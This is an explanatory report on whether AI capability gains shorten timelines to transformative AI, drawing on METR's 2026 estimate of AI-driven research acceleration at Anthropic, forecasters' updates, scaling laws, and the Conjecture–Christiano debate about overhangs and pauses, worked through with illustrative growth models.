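# Do Current Capability Advances Shorten AI Timelines? The Drivers of AI Progress and the Weakness of Long-Run Models

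## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone in this report is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. People who follow the field often revise their timelines when an AI system does something new, usually because they think transformative AI has come closer. But "closer" has two senses, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other.

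Both senses appear in a case from November 2026. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to find out how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express quotes the passage in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On that estimate, Anthropic made roughly two years of ordinary progress in one year.

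### The causal claim and the evidential claim

METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that by October 2026 most of it came from AI, because Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors. If that is right, the abilities of today's models make later models, and perhaps transformative AI, arrive sooner than they otherwise would, which is the causal claim.

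Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a different conclusion from the same figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029. All of them now think it likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecasts because METR's numbers surprised them. They read the numbers as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. This is the evidential claim, which holds that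 the advance shows the milestone was always nearer than the forecaster believed.

The causal claim is about how a world with the advance differs from one without it. The evidential claim is about how learning of the advance changes our beliefs about a single world. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He made only minor changes to his expectations because he had made the major ones earlier and had already allowed for the speed-up in his forecast. He therefore accepted the causal claim, but mostly not the evidential one.

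The reverse happened in April 2026. Kokotajlo had thought that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would need to succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the requirement to one year (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He changed his mind about how much further AI had to improve, and this revision doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 having sped up anyone's research.

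Most advances support both claims, but unequally, which makes it easy to confuse one claim with the other. In the November case, the support for each can be partly separated. The simplest extrapolation that Lifland and colleagues ran assumes that automation won't speed up progress beyond its recent pace, and it still puts SAR before the end of 2027. Much of their revision would therefore hold even if the feedback from AI to AI research stopped growing.

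Both conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot check. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much.

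### Which milestone, and what kind of forecast

A useful timeline is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of reaching a milestone by 2028, by 2035, and by other dates. A single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is or, what causes more confusion, which milestone they mean. thezvi lists several things people may mean when they give a date, including the development of a system with particular abilities, some impact in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These milestones could be years apart.

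Comparing dates for different milestones can mislead readers about how a forecast has changed, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts show. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI for which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, his median for SAR was the end of 2028. The second date is later because SAR is a harder milestone, since a researcher must also choose which experiments are worth running. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter, but a reader who took both dates as forecasts of "advanced AI" would conclude that Kokotajlo's had lengthened by about half a year.

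None of these milestones is transformative AI as defined above, because that definition concerns an effect on the world. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in its data centre before anything outside had changed. Getting from a forecast of SAR to a forecast of transformative AI requires assumptions about how quickly such a system would produce more capable ones and how quickly those would spread through the economy. Mowshowitz expects SAR to produce more capable systems quickly. Someone who expects decades of slow adoption could accept his date for SAR and still have a long timeline for transformative AI.

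### Compute, data and algorithms

Developers have three inputs for making a better model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Data is the material the model learns from, which was once mostly raw web text and is now heavily filtered and often synthetic. Algorithms are the network's design and training procedure. The best-known algorithmic change was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling text, to the transformer, which current language models are built on.

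A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the inputs. In its simplest form, for compute alone, it is

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Then ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and another factor of ten cuts what remains by 11% again. Steady improvement therefore needs compute to grow exponentially. The curve has no dates in it, and it predicts loss, from which nobody can simply read off which jobs a model will be able to do.

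The constants hold for one recipe of data and algorithms, and changing the recipe moves the curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in a newsletter post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The difference is due to software progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Many papers call this "algorithmic progress", although better data also contributes to it. Its speed is very uncertain. The post offers a guess of a factor of ten a year, with an 80% credible interval from two to fifty.

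Effective compute puts the two sources of improvement on one scale:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP. This year it uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better data and algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods on 15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 15, with a factor of five from more compute and a factor of three from greater efficiency.

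Because the factors multiply, their shares of the gain are calculated with logarithms. In this example, extra compute accounts for about 59% of the gain (log 5 ÷ log 15) and software for the other 41%. If the developer could no longer afford larger training runs, effective compute would still triple each year if software progress kept its pace. That is doubtful, because the formula assumes the same efficiency gain for small and large training runs, but some changes of method give larger gains when a developer uses more compute. For these scale-dependent innovations, growth in compute and growth in efficiency are not separate, and a stop in one would slow the other.

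### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A layman can't tell what a model can do from its loss or effective compute. Much of the public argument relies on two other measures, which are based on tests.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the measure of difficulty. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The horizon depends heavily on which rate is used. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, more than ten times its 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A model with a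 50% horizon of five hours fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so it cannot be relied on to do them unsupervised. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described coding agents as "reliably" completing some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

METR published its newest time-horizon values on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The enlarged test set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier chart had shown a doubling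 every four months. Dividing a working week by Opus 4.5's five hours would not give a valid growth rate, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The update also covers work that calls for judgment, where models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By early December there was a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged smarter than its predecessors but in many respects less useful.

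The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, with more credit for success on the harder ones. Epoch AI combines them because a single benchmark no longer separates the best models once they score close to full marks, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 50% better than one that scores 100. The useful figure is the number of points gained per year.

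METR's figure of 1.9 is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's chart shows AECI rising about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. METR's estimate of the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

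Both measures show that progress has continued through 2026, but they agree less on whether it has sped up. A fall in the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 means progress is about a tenth faster, far less than the near-doubling in AECI. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ, but they are a reason to be careful about saying "AI progress has doubled in speed" for the whole field.

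### Four views of what a gain is worth

People who accept all these numbers still disagree about what they imply for transformative AI, and their positions fall roughly into four.

- Gains count in full: a capability gain today brings transformative AI forward by about as much as it appears to, and a surprising gain should shorten forecasts accordingly, which is close to how Lifland and colleagues treat the METR result.
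- Gains count in part: the gain is real, but some of today's speed draws on money, chips or easy improvements that later progress would have used, so part of the time gained now is lost again afterwards.
- Gains say little: benchmarks and time horizons reward tidy, checkable tasks, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that extrapolating them greatly overstates what AI manages in real research work.
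- No model can tell: the link between present measurements and distant milestones is too poorly understood to turn a gain into a number of months. Even Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

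## The case that capability gains now bring transformative AI closer

People who think today's capability gains count in full toward transformative AI argue that developers build each AI system on what they learned from earlier ones. A gain today therefore gives all later developers a better starting point, and every later milestone arrives sooner. Some of the strongest proponents of this argument make it because they fear that faster progress.

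*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, is a clear example. It addresses safety researchers whose work also makes AI more capable. It treats the first deployment of a "lethal" AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the deadline for solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In Conjecture's view, anyone who gives unaligned AGI more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should regard faster public progress as obviously bad. This milestone isn't transformative AI, but the argument about timing applies to any threshold of capability.

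### Whether someone else would have done it

Conjecture gave two replies to researchers who thought advancing capabilities did little harm if others would soon do the same work.

The first was that people often overestimate how soon others would act. Few researchers worked at the frontier, and they felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could go unused for a long time. The second was that the excuse fails if everyone relies on it, because many small accelerations add up to a large one.

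The second reply is right about the total, but it doesn't show that any one contribution is large. Suppose ten teams could discover the same training method, each two weeks after the one before. The field would lose at most two weeks if any one team held back, but at least twenty if all ten did. So whether "an advance" shortens timelines depends on which advances we imagine removing. Removing one company's release may change timelines very little, while removing a whole year of the field's gains would change them a lot.

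Conjecture's first reply was stronger in early 2023 than it is now. It assumed that heavy competition makes markets efficient, and competition among AI developers has since become intense. If a company withheld a good idea today, a rival would probably find it sooner than in 2020. By Conjecture's reasoning, a typical single advance therefore matters less than it used to.

Some advances may be exceptions. In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Conjecture argued that the field didn't have to end up building large, general-purpose language models. It thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had settled the direction by drawing attention to scaling, and that researchers might otherwise have pursued symbolic systems, or small networks that each handle part of a problem. If that is right, most of GPT-3's effect came from changing what everyone else built, which an estimate of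 how many months early it arrived would miss. Conjecture offered this as a high-level view without a detailed model, and there is no way to test what would have happened otherwise.

### How much time one jump saves

Conjecture also used growth curves to argue that a slight increase in capabilities now can bring catastrophe significantly closer. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. The company drew two such curves, one starting slightly higher than the other. The gap between them widened, and the higher curve crossed the line marked as lethal AGI much earlier.

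Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected that the increase in the drawing was too large to call slight, since it amounted to a third to a half of all the time left before the catastrophe. He thought an effect that large would require something like a training method that gets GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's compute.

Shah's more general point was that exponentials are memoryless. If a discovery moves an exponential to where it would have been a year from now, each later milestone comes exactly one year early, however far away it is. Shah soon replaced the comment containing that line, but another commenter had already quoted it, and Shah made the same point again with the equation for exponential growth.

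To illustrate his point, suppose capability doubles every four months and a discovery immediately adds one doubling. A threshold three doublings away would then take 8 months to reach instead of 12, and one twenty doublings away would take 76 months instead of 80. The discovery brings both thresholds four months closer.

Conjecture replied that the drawing was only an aid to intuition, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. Compounding at 20% a year, that money is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, but it doesn't answer Shah, because a timeline depends on how much sooner investment reaches a given level, and compounding doesn't change that. Suppose total investment starts at $10 billion (a figure chosen only to complete the example). After ten years at 20% it reaches about $62 billion, or $74 billion if it starts from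 $12 billion. The gap has grown from $2 billion to about $12 billion, but the larger investment is still exactly one year ahead, because $62 billion grows to $74 billion in one more year.

The result doesn't require exponential growth. Write C for capability and suppose the speed of progress depends only on C, through some function f:

dC/dt = f(C)

The time needed to get from the present level C₀ to a threshold C* is then

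T = ∫ dC / f(C), from C₀ to C*

A free jump from C₀ to C₁ removes the part of the integral between those two levels and leaves the rest unchanged. The time saved is therefore

∫ dC / f(C), from C₀ to C₁

which is exactly how long ordinary progress would have taken to make the same gain. The threshold C* doesn't appear in it.

Hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential, does not rescue the larger claim. One commenter who shared much of Conjecture's worry had wondered whether it might, while accepting Shah's point for exponentials. If capability C grows at a rate f(C) = kC², it reaches infinity after a time of 1/(kC). Doubling C halves that time, which saves 1/(2kC), the same amount of time that ordinary progress from C to 2C would have taken.

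Conjecture's emphasis on early gains is partly right when growth is accelerating. If four successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, skipping the first saves eight months and skipping the last saves one. The early doubling saves more time only because it would have taken longer. A gain equal to one month of ordinary progress saves one month whenever it comes.

So the curve argument supports the causal claim only if taken at face value, and only for gains beyond what would have happened anyway. A new model that arrives when expected and at the expected level is part of the original curve, so it does not bring transformative AI closer.

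There is a little historical evidence on whether a jump in progress makes later advances come sooner. In the same comment thread, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, described an unpublished attempt to distinguish between two models of progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, with individual technologies somewhat above or below it. A spectacular advance is then evidence about where the trend is, but doesn't cause later advances to come sooner. In the other, advances arrive at random and accumulate, so a large one brings every later level closer, as the causal claim requires.

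The group looked at past advances in AI and other technologies, and the researcher reported that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress. This is consistent with an advance keeping its full value without speeding up later progress. The evidence is weak, though, because the researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also still exponential, so they may be a poor guide to a technology nearing the top of its S-curve. The comment also describes the result inconsistently, both as finding no effect and as failing to find that advances are independent of earlier ones.

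### How a gain could change the speed of progress

A jump in capability can bring transformative AI closer by more than the time the jump itself saves if it also changes f so that later progress is faster at any level of capability. Impressive results could do this by attracting money, staff and competitors. AI that helps with AI research could also do it.

Conjecture and one of its critics argued about whether this was true of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture believed that the idea had circulated for years in a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, and that its slow spread had held back progress a great deal. Once the idea became public, developers began training models on it, with Google's PaLM as Conjecture's example. The models became more useful to customers and looked more powerful to outsiders, which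 attracted attention and investment.

The critic found this implausible. He thought that chain-of-thought became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside the AI companies had already discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. If there was an effect, he added, nearly all of it must have come through the growth of investment. They disagreed about how much the delay mattered, but both thought it could affect timelines through investment.

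The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how much this could matter. Capability doubles every four months at first. In the last column, the attention that follows an extra doubling also shortens the doubling time to 3.5 months.

| Distance to the threshold | No jump | One free doubling | One free doubling and faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
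| 8 doublings | 32 months | 28 months | 24.5 months |
| 20 doublings | 80 months | 76 months | 66.5 months |

For the threshold eight doublings away, the jump saves 4 months and the faster pace saves another 3.5. For the threshold twenty doublings away, the jump still saves 4 months, but the faster pace saves 9.5. In this example, a small change does have a larger effect on more distant milestones, as Conjecture claimed, but only because the faster pace lasts.

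Competition is one reason to expect such a change. When one company pulls ahead, its rivals have to spend more or lose customers. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for selling its shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI, and that it wouldn't slow the pace of development on its own. A company selling shares has reasons to make its strategy sound necessary. Still, if Anthropic's rivals see their position the same way, a gain at one company will push the others to move faster.

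### What the money has done

If capability gains attract money, revenue should rise as models improve, and Anthropic's has. It grew fourteenfold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The second quarter of 2026 accounted for $11.56 billion of that, more than double the remaining $4.7 billion or so from the first quarter. By comparison, revenue for 2023 through 2025 combined was $5.0 billion.

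Kahawatungu is a minor outlet, but its main figures agree with better-known reporting. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) gives the same half-year revenue in rounded form and the same net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* also gives both figures, and puts second-quarter revenue growth at 1,368% over a year earlier. All three accounts rely on the same filing, so their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly. Misleading investors in a prospectus has legal consequences, so the filing is a better source than the unnamed people or company announcements that figures about AI companies tend to come from.

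Kahawatungu reports that about $72.4 billion of the loss is a non-cash accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, rather than money spent on AI development. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

The last two figures matter for timing because money can't speed up research until it is spent. At the time of the filing, Anthropic had not yet spent most of what investors had given it. If the recent gains have attracted capital that will speed up later progress, most of that effect is still to come.

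But the company has promised to spend far more than it holds. Its named contracts for computing power, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and four other suppliers, add up to roughly $637 billion by Kahawatungu's count, or nearly fourteen years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at about $800 billion. These totals are less certain than the revenue figures, because some of the contracts state a maximum ("up to" $114.5 billion with Google, for instance, over the years to 2033) and the company may try to renegotiate if its sales disappoint.

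Other large technology firms are raising money on this scale. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Neither figure measures annual capital spending.

### Whether the gains caused the spending

Anthropic's revenue rose fastest in the period when, by METR's estimate, its models began to improve about twice as fast. Better models probably brought in some of that money. According to the retention figure that Kahawatungu takes from the filing, customers who were already paying Anthropic were spending about nine times as much by September 2026 as a year before. Publicity can't easily explain the increase, because these customers already knew about the product. An improved product is a better explanation,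 although some customers would have extended a successful trial to the rest of the company even if the models had stayed the same.

But money also increases capability. Developers spend it on training compute, and more compute makes better models, so revenue and capability would rise together even if no investor reacted to a benchmark score. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes Anthropic's growth as fuelled by Big Tech's spending, which puts the spending first. Past sales of $5 billion also can't explain $637 billion in contract commitments. Anthropic and its suppliers are acting on what they expect future models to earn, so some of the money arrived before the capability it is supposed to follow.

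One company's sales are also a poor guide to the whole field. The causal argument holds only if the total money available for AI development rises. If a customer moves its budget from OpenAI to Anthropic because Claude has become better at programming, Anthropic's revenue goes up but that total stays the same.

Investors also don't always respond to progress by paying more. In one week when Anthropic's models hadn't become worse, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an event. Doubts about whether data centres would pay for themselves had already led to a worldwide sell-off in AI shares. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it was probably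 picking up in the fourth.

The hardest thing to establish is what investors would have done without the gain. In the example where the threshold is eight doublings away, suppose the extra money would have come anyway, but a year later. Without the gain, progress continues at four months per doubling for a year, then at 3.5, and reaches the threshold after 29.5 months. With the gain it still takes 24.5 months, so the gain saves 5 months, compared with 7.5 if the money would never have come without it. We can't tell from revenue figures which case is closer to the truth, because they cover only what happened with the gain. A spending plan that a company made before a surprising release and revised soon after it would be better evidence.

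## The case that time gained now is partly lost later

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, accepts that better AI attracts money and speeds up later work. But he expects progress after an early gain to be slower than it would otherwise have been, which offsets part of the gain.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Critics said that RLHF had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. One of his replies was that withholding it would have delayed progress only temporarily, because the public would have kept underestimating AI and developers would have rushed to catch up once its real abilities became clear. He likewise argued that if developers increase their budgets slowly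 now, they will have more room to increase them quickly later, so he would rather see transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one.

### Why a year might become half a year

Conjecture criticised this argument in the post discussed in the previous section, and Christiano replied in the comments. He suggested that making AI look a year better now might bring the end point about half a year closer. He was confident that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, but offered the half-year only as a plausible size for the effect. By the end point he meant AI that could cause a catastrophe, not transformative AI, though the argument works for either.

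He reasoned that several other things have to happen before the end point, each at its own pace. Investors raise their spending in steps, chipmakers improve their chips, new researchers learn the field, and companies work out how to turn models into products. Impressive AI can speed up all of these, but he thought by less than a year for each year that AI itself gains.

Christiano also imagined that OpenAI's GPT-3 had appeared in 2010 instead of 2020. He guessed that the field would have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. The head start would have shrunk from ten years to five because developers would already have used up the easy ideas and been paying for larger training runs. The ratio is again one half, but this is a second guess by the same person, and it can't be tested.

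In another comment in the thread, the commenter, probably Christiano again, guesses that capabilities research makes up less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines. The rest includes hardware progress, experience with products and growth in the number of skilled people. If these shares add up, moving research alone forward by a year would bring the end point less than four months closer. More than two months of the half-year would then have to come from investors, chipmakers and others responding to the better models. Neither guess is based on data, and the shares may not add up this way.

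Investors' response may be small. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone, probably Christiano, considered the claim that ChatGPT had attracted an extra $10 billion in investment. He compared this with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes it an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He added that the estimate depends on how fast investment was already growing and how much skilled staff matter, and that ChatGPT had other accelerating effects.

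### Counting research effort

The previous section's formula for the time a jump saves assumes that the speed of progress depends only on capability, so none of that time is lost later. Christiano's other processes depend partly on the date. The following model illustrates how that changes the result, though neither the model nor its numbers are his.

Let software quality depend on cumulative research effort, E, which is all the work that researchers have done so far. If they put in an effort of L per year, then after t years

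E(t) = E(0) + ∫ L(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = t

and the field reaches the threshold when E reaches some fixed level E*. A gain worth one year of today's effort adds L(now) to the total, which leaves researchers with that much less to do. But they save the time at the end, when they are working at the rate L(later). The number of years saved is therefore

L(now) / L(later)

as long as effort is steady over the stretch that they skip.

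Suppose researchers have 8 units of work left. They do 1 unit a year for two years, then 2 units a year because the field has grown, and finish after five years. If a discovery today removes one unit of the work, they finish after four and a half years. That unit would take a year at today's pace, but removing it saves only half a year because the larger field would have done it in six months. If effort had grown tenfold instead of doubling, the discovery would have saved only about five weeks.

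The discount disappears when effort rises with capability. Suppose effort doubles when researchers have completed 2 units of work, whatever the date, because better models attract money or do some of the research themselves. The discovery then brings the doubling forward by a year, so it saves the full year. The middle row of the table shows a mixed case, in which the discovery brings the doubling forward by only six months.

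| When yearly effort doubles | Finish without the discovery | Finish with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years, whatever happens | 5 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| After two years, or 18 months with the discovery | 5 years | 4.25 years | 9 months |
| After 2 units of work, whatever the date | 5 years | 4 years | 12 months |

Christiano made his estimate in 2023, when AI did little AI research and effort grew mainly through hiring and larger budgets. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, part of research effort now rises with capability. That would move the field toward the bottom of the table, and his estimate of half a year may be too low for a gain made today. Some discount would remain, because AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, and chip factories take time to build even with better models.

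The discount can also reverse. If investors lose interest and research effort halves before the field reaches the threshold, a year's worth of effort today saves two years of later work. Someone who expects the AI boom to end in a crash should therefore give more weight to gains made during the boom.

The size of the discount also depends on the kind of gain. Christiano thought it was especially large for ideas such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, because they are fairly obvious and quick to put into use, so developers who had missed them could have caught up quickly. By the same reasoning, the discount is smaller for an extra chip factory, because even a larger field can't build one in a few weeks. Nor can the discount apply to everything at once. If ideas, chips, money and trained staff all arrived a year early, the end point would come a full year sooner.

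A tool that makes researchers more productive doesn't fit the model's L(now)/L(later) rule. It raises the effective effort in every later year rather than completing a fixed piece of work, so it saves more time the further away the threshold is.

The historical evidence gives Christiano's view little support. In a reply to him, an AI Impacts researcher said their best guess was that he was right. But the researcher's unpublished comparison of technologies, described in the previous section, showed no slowdown after large advances, and progress should have slowed if early gains used up later ones. However, the group had not tested the model the researcher found most realistic, in which the pool of possible advances is limited and each discovery leaves fewer for later. They left it out because progress in their data wasn't slowing down.

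All of this concerns the causal claim. If an advance arrives a year earlier than a forecaster expected, it may be because chips, investment and research were all further along than the forecaster knew. The forecaster may then have to move the end point a full year earlier, even if Christiano is right about the discount.

### Overhangs

Christiano's argument about RLHF is about overhangs, which are capabilities that existing resources would already allow but that nobody has yet used. For example, a model has an overhang if it could solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning, but nobody has thought to ask it to. The longer developers leave an overhang unused, the more they can gain in a short time once they notice it. Using the capability early speeds up progress now but makes later progress less abrupt.

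Conjecture called this a dangerous argument for getting as much as possible out of existing AI systems. It objected that closing an overhang is itself a capability advance. Discovering a new ability in a model makes AI more capable in practice, and developers will build that ability into the next model sooner.

Rohin Shah replied that Christiano had never denied this. Christiano had argued that discovering a capability has a benefit as well as a drawback, since it leaves less for developers to discover suddenly later. Shah is right, but his reply doesn't settle how much time is lost, because closing an overhang still takes work.

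Another commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only remaining obstacle to AGI. Closing it brings AGI forward by however long it would otherwise have stayed open, and none of that time is lost later because there is no later progress to slow down. In the second, AGI is certain to arrive in exactly X years. Someone presses a button that instantly completes half of those X years of research, but all research then stops until the ordinary schedule catches up, so AGI still arrives on the original date.

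Real cases lie between these two. According to the same commenter, closing an overhang is clearly harmless only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early has no further effects, such as investors spending more after an impressive demonstration or researchers learning more from extra time with the new ability. These conditions are very strict. The previous section gave reasons to think that impressive models attract money, so closing an overhang today probably brings transformative AI somewhat closer, though by less than the size of the jump suggests.

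### If computing power also sets the pace of software

Christiano treats chips and investment as separate processes that move at their own pace. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster with long timelines, goes further and argues that growth in computing power also drives progress in algorithms. Erdil made the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Seth Herd summarised it in a comment under ryan_greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). Companies have expanded their computing power quickly by spending more on it each year, but they can't increase spending at that pace forever. When spending growth slows, Erdil expects algorithmic progress to slow as well.

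Such a link is plausible because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and because some improvements help only in large training runs. A later section covers experiments on how strong the second effect is.

The link makes a large difference to timelines. ryan_greenblatt estimates that frontier training compute could grow about 3.5-fold a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of 2.6 and cheaper computation a factor of 1.35. If software progress contributes another factor of three a year, a figure chosen for illustration, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and takes about 2.9 years to grow a thousandfold.

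If spending stops growing, only the factor of 1.35 from cheaper computation remains. The same thousandfold gain then takes 4.9 years if software progress continues as before. Software progress may instead slow in proportion to the growth of compute, where the proportion is between logarithms, so halving the number of doublings in compute also halves the number of doublings in software efficiency. The software factor then falls from 3 to about 1.3, and the gain takes 12.3 years. In that case, a forecast that extrapolated from progress during the spending boom would be about nine years too early.

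Erdil's argument also affects how much a capability gain today shortens timelines. Suppose impressive models persuade investors to spend sooner, but there is a limit to what they can spend. Spending then reaches the same limit earlier. A milestone that the field would reach before the limit may come much sooner, but one far beyond it comes only a little sooner, because most of the work toward it happens after spending has levelled off. This would change if AI earned enough to raise the limit, and Anthropic's revenue growth is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

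Herd thought Erdil was probably partly right. But he expected companies to put more effort into algorithms once extra computing power became harder to obtain, since they could spend the money on research instead. He therefore saw little reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow, and thought it might speed up. That depends on how well researchers can replace large experiments with small ones or with better reasoning, because adding researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

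METR found that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. This is evidence against the simplest version of Erdil's view, in which software progress speeds up only when compute growth does. It doesn't test his main prediction, though, because Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period, and nobody has yet seen a leading AI company keep improving its software for years without adding chips.

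### Whether a pause buys as much time as it lasts

If a year gained now brings the finish forward by only half a year, a year lost now may also delay it by only half a year. In the illustration above, suppose all researchers stop work for the first year while the field continues to train staff and build data centres. They do 1 unit in the second year and the remaining 7 at 2 units a year, so they finish after five and a half years instead of five, a delay of six months from a one-year pause.

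A pause causes a longer delay if it comes later. If researchers stop for the fourth year, after effort has already doubled, they finish after six years, a full year later than they would have without the pause. A pause also delays the finish by its full length if chip production, hiring and everything else stop growing too, so that the field resumes exactly where it left off. The delay could be even longer than the pause if investors lost confidence and didn't come back.

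Christiano also preferred a late pause because he thought time close to the end point was more valuable. Safety researchers could then study the systems that posed the danger. In his example, a later year is worth two present ones. An early one-year pause would then gain a year now but lose half a year later. The two are worth the same, so there would be no net benefit. Even so, he thought in 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

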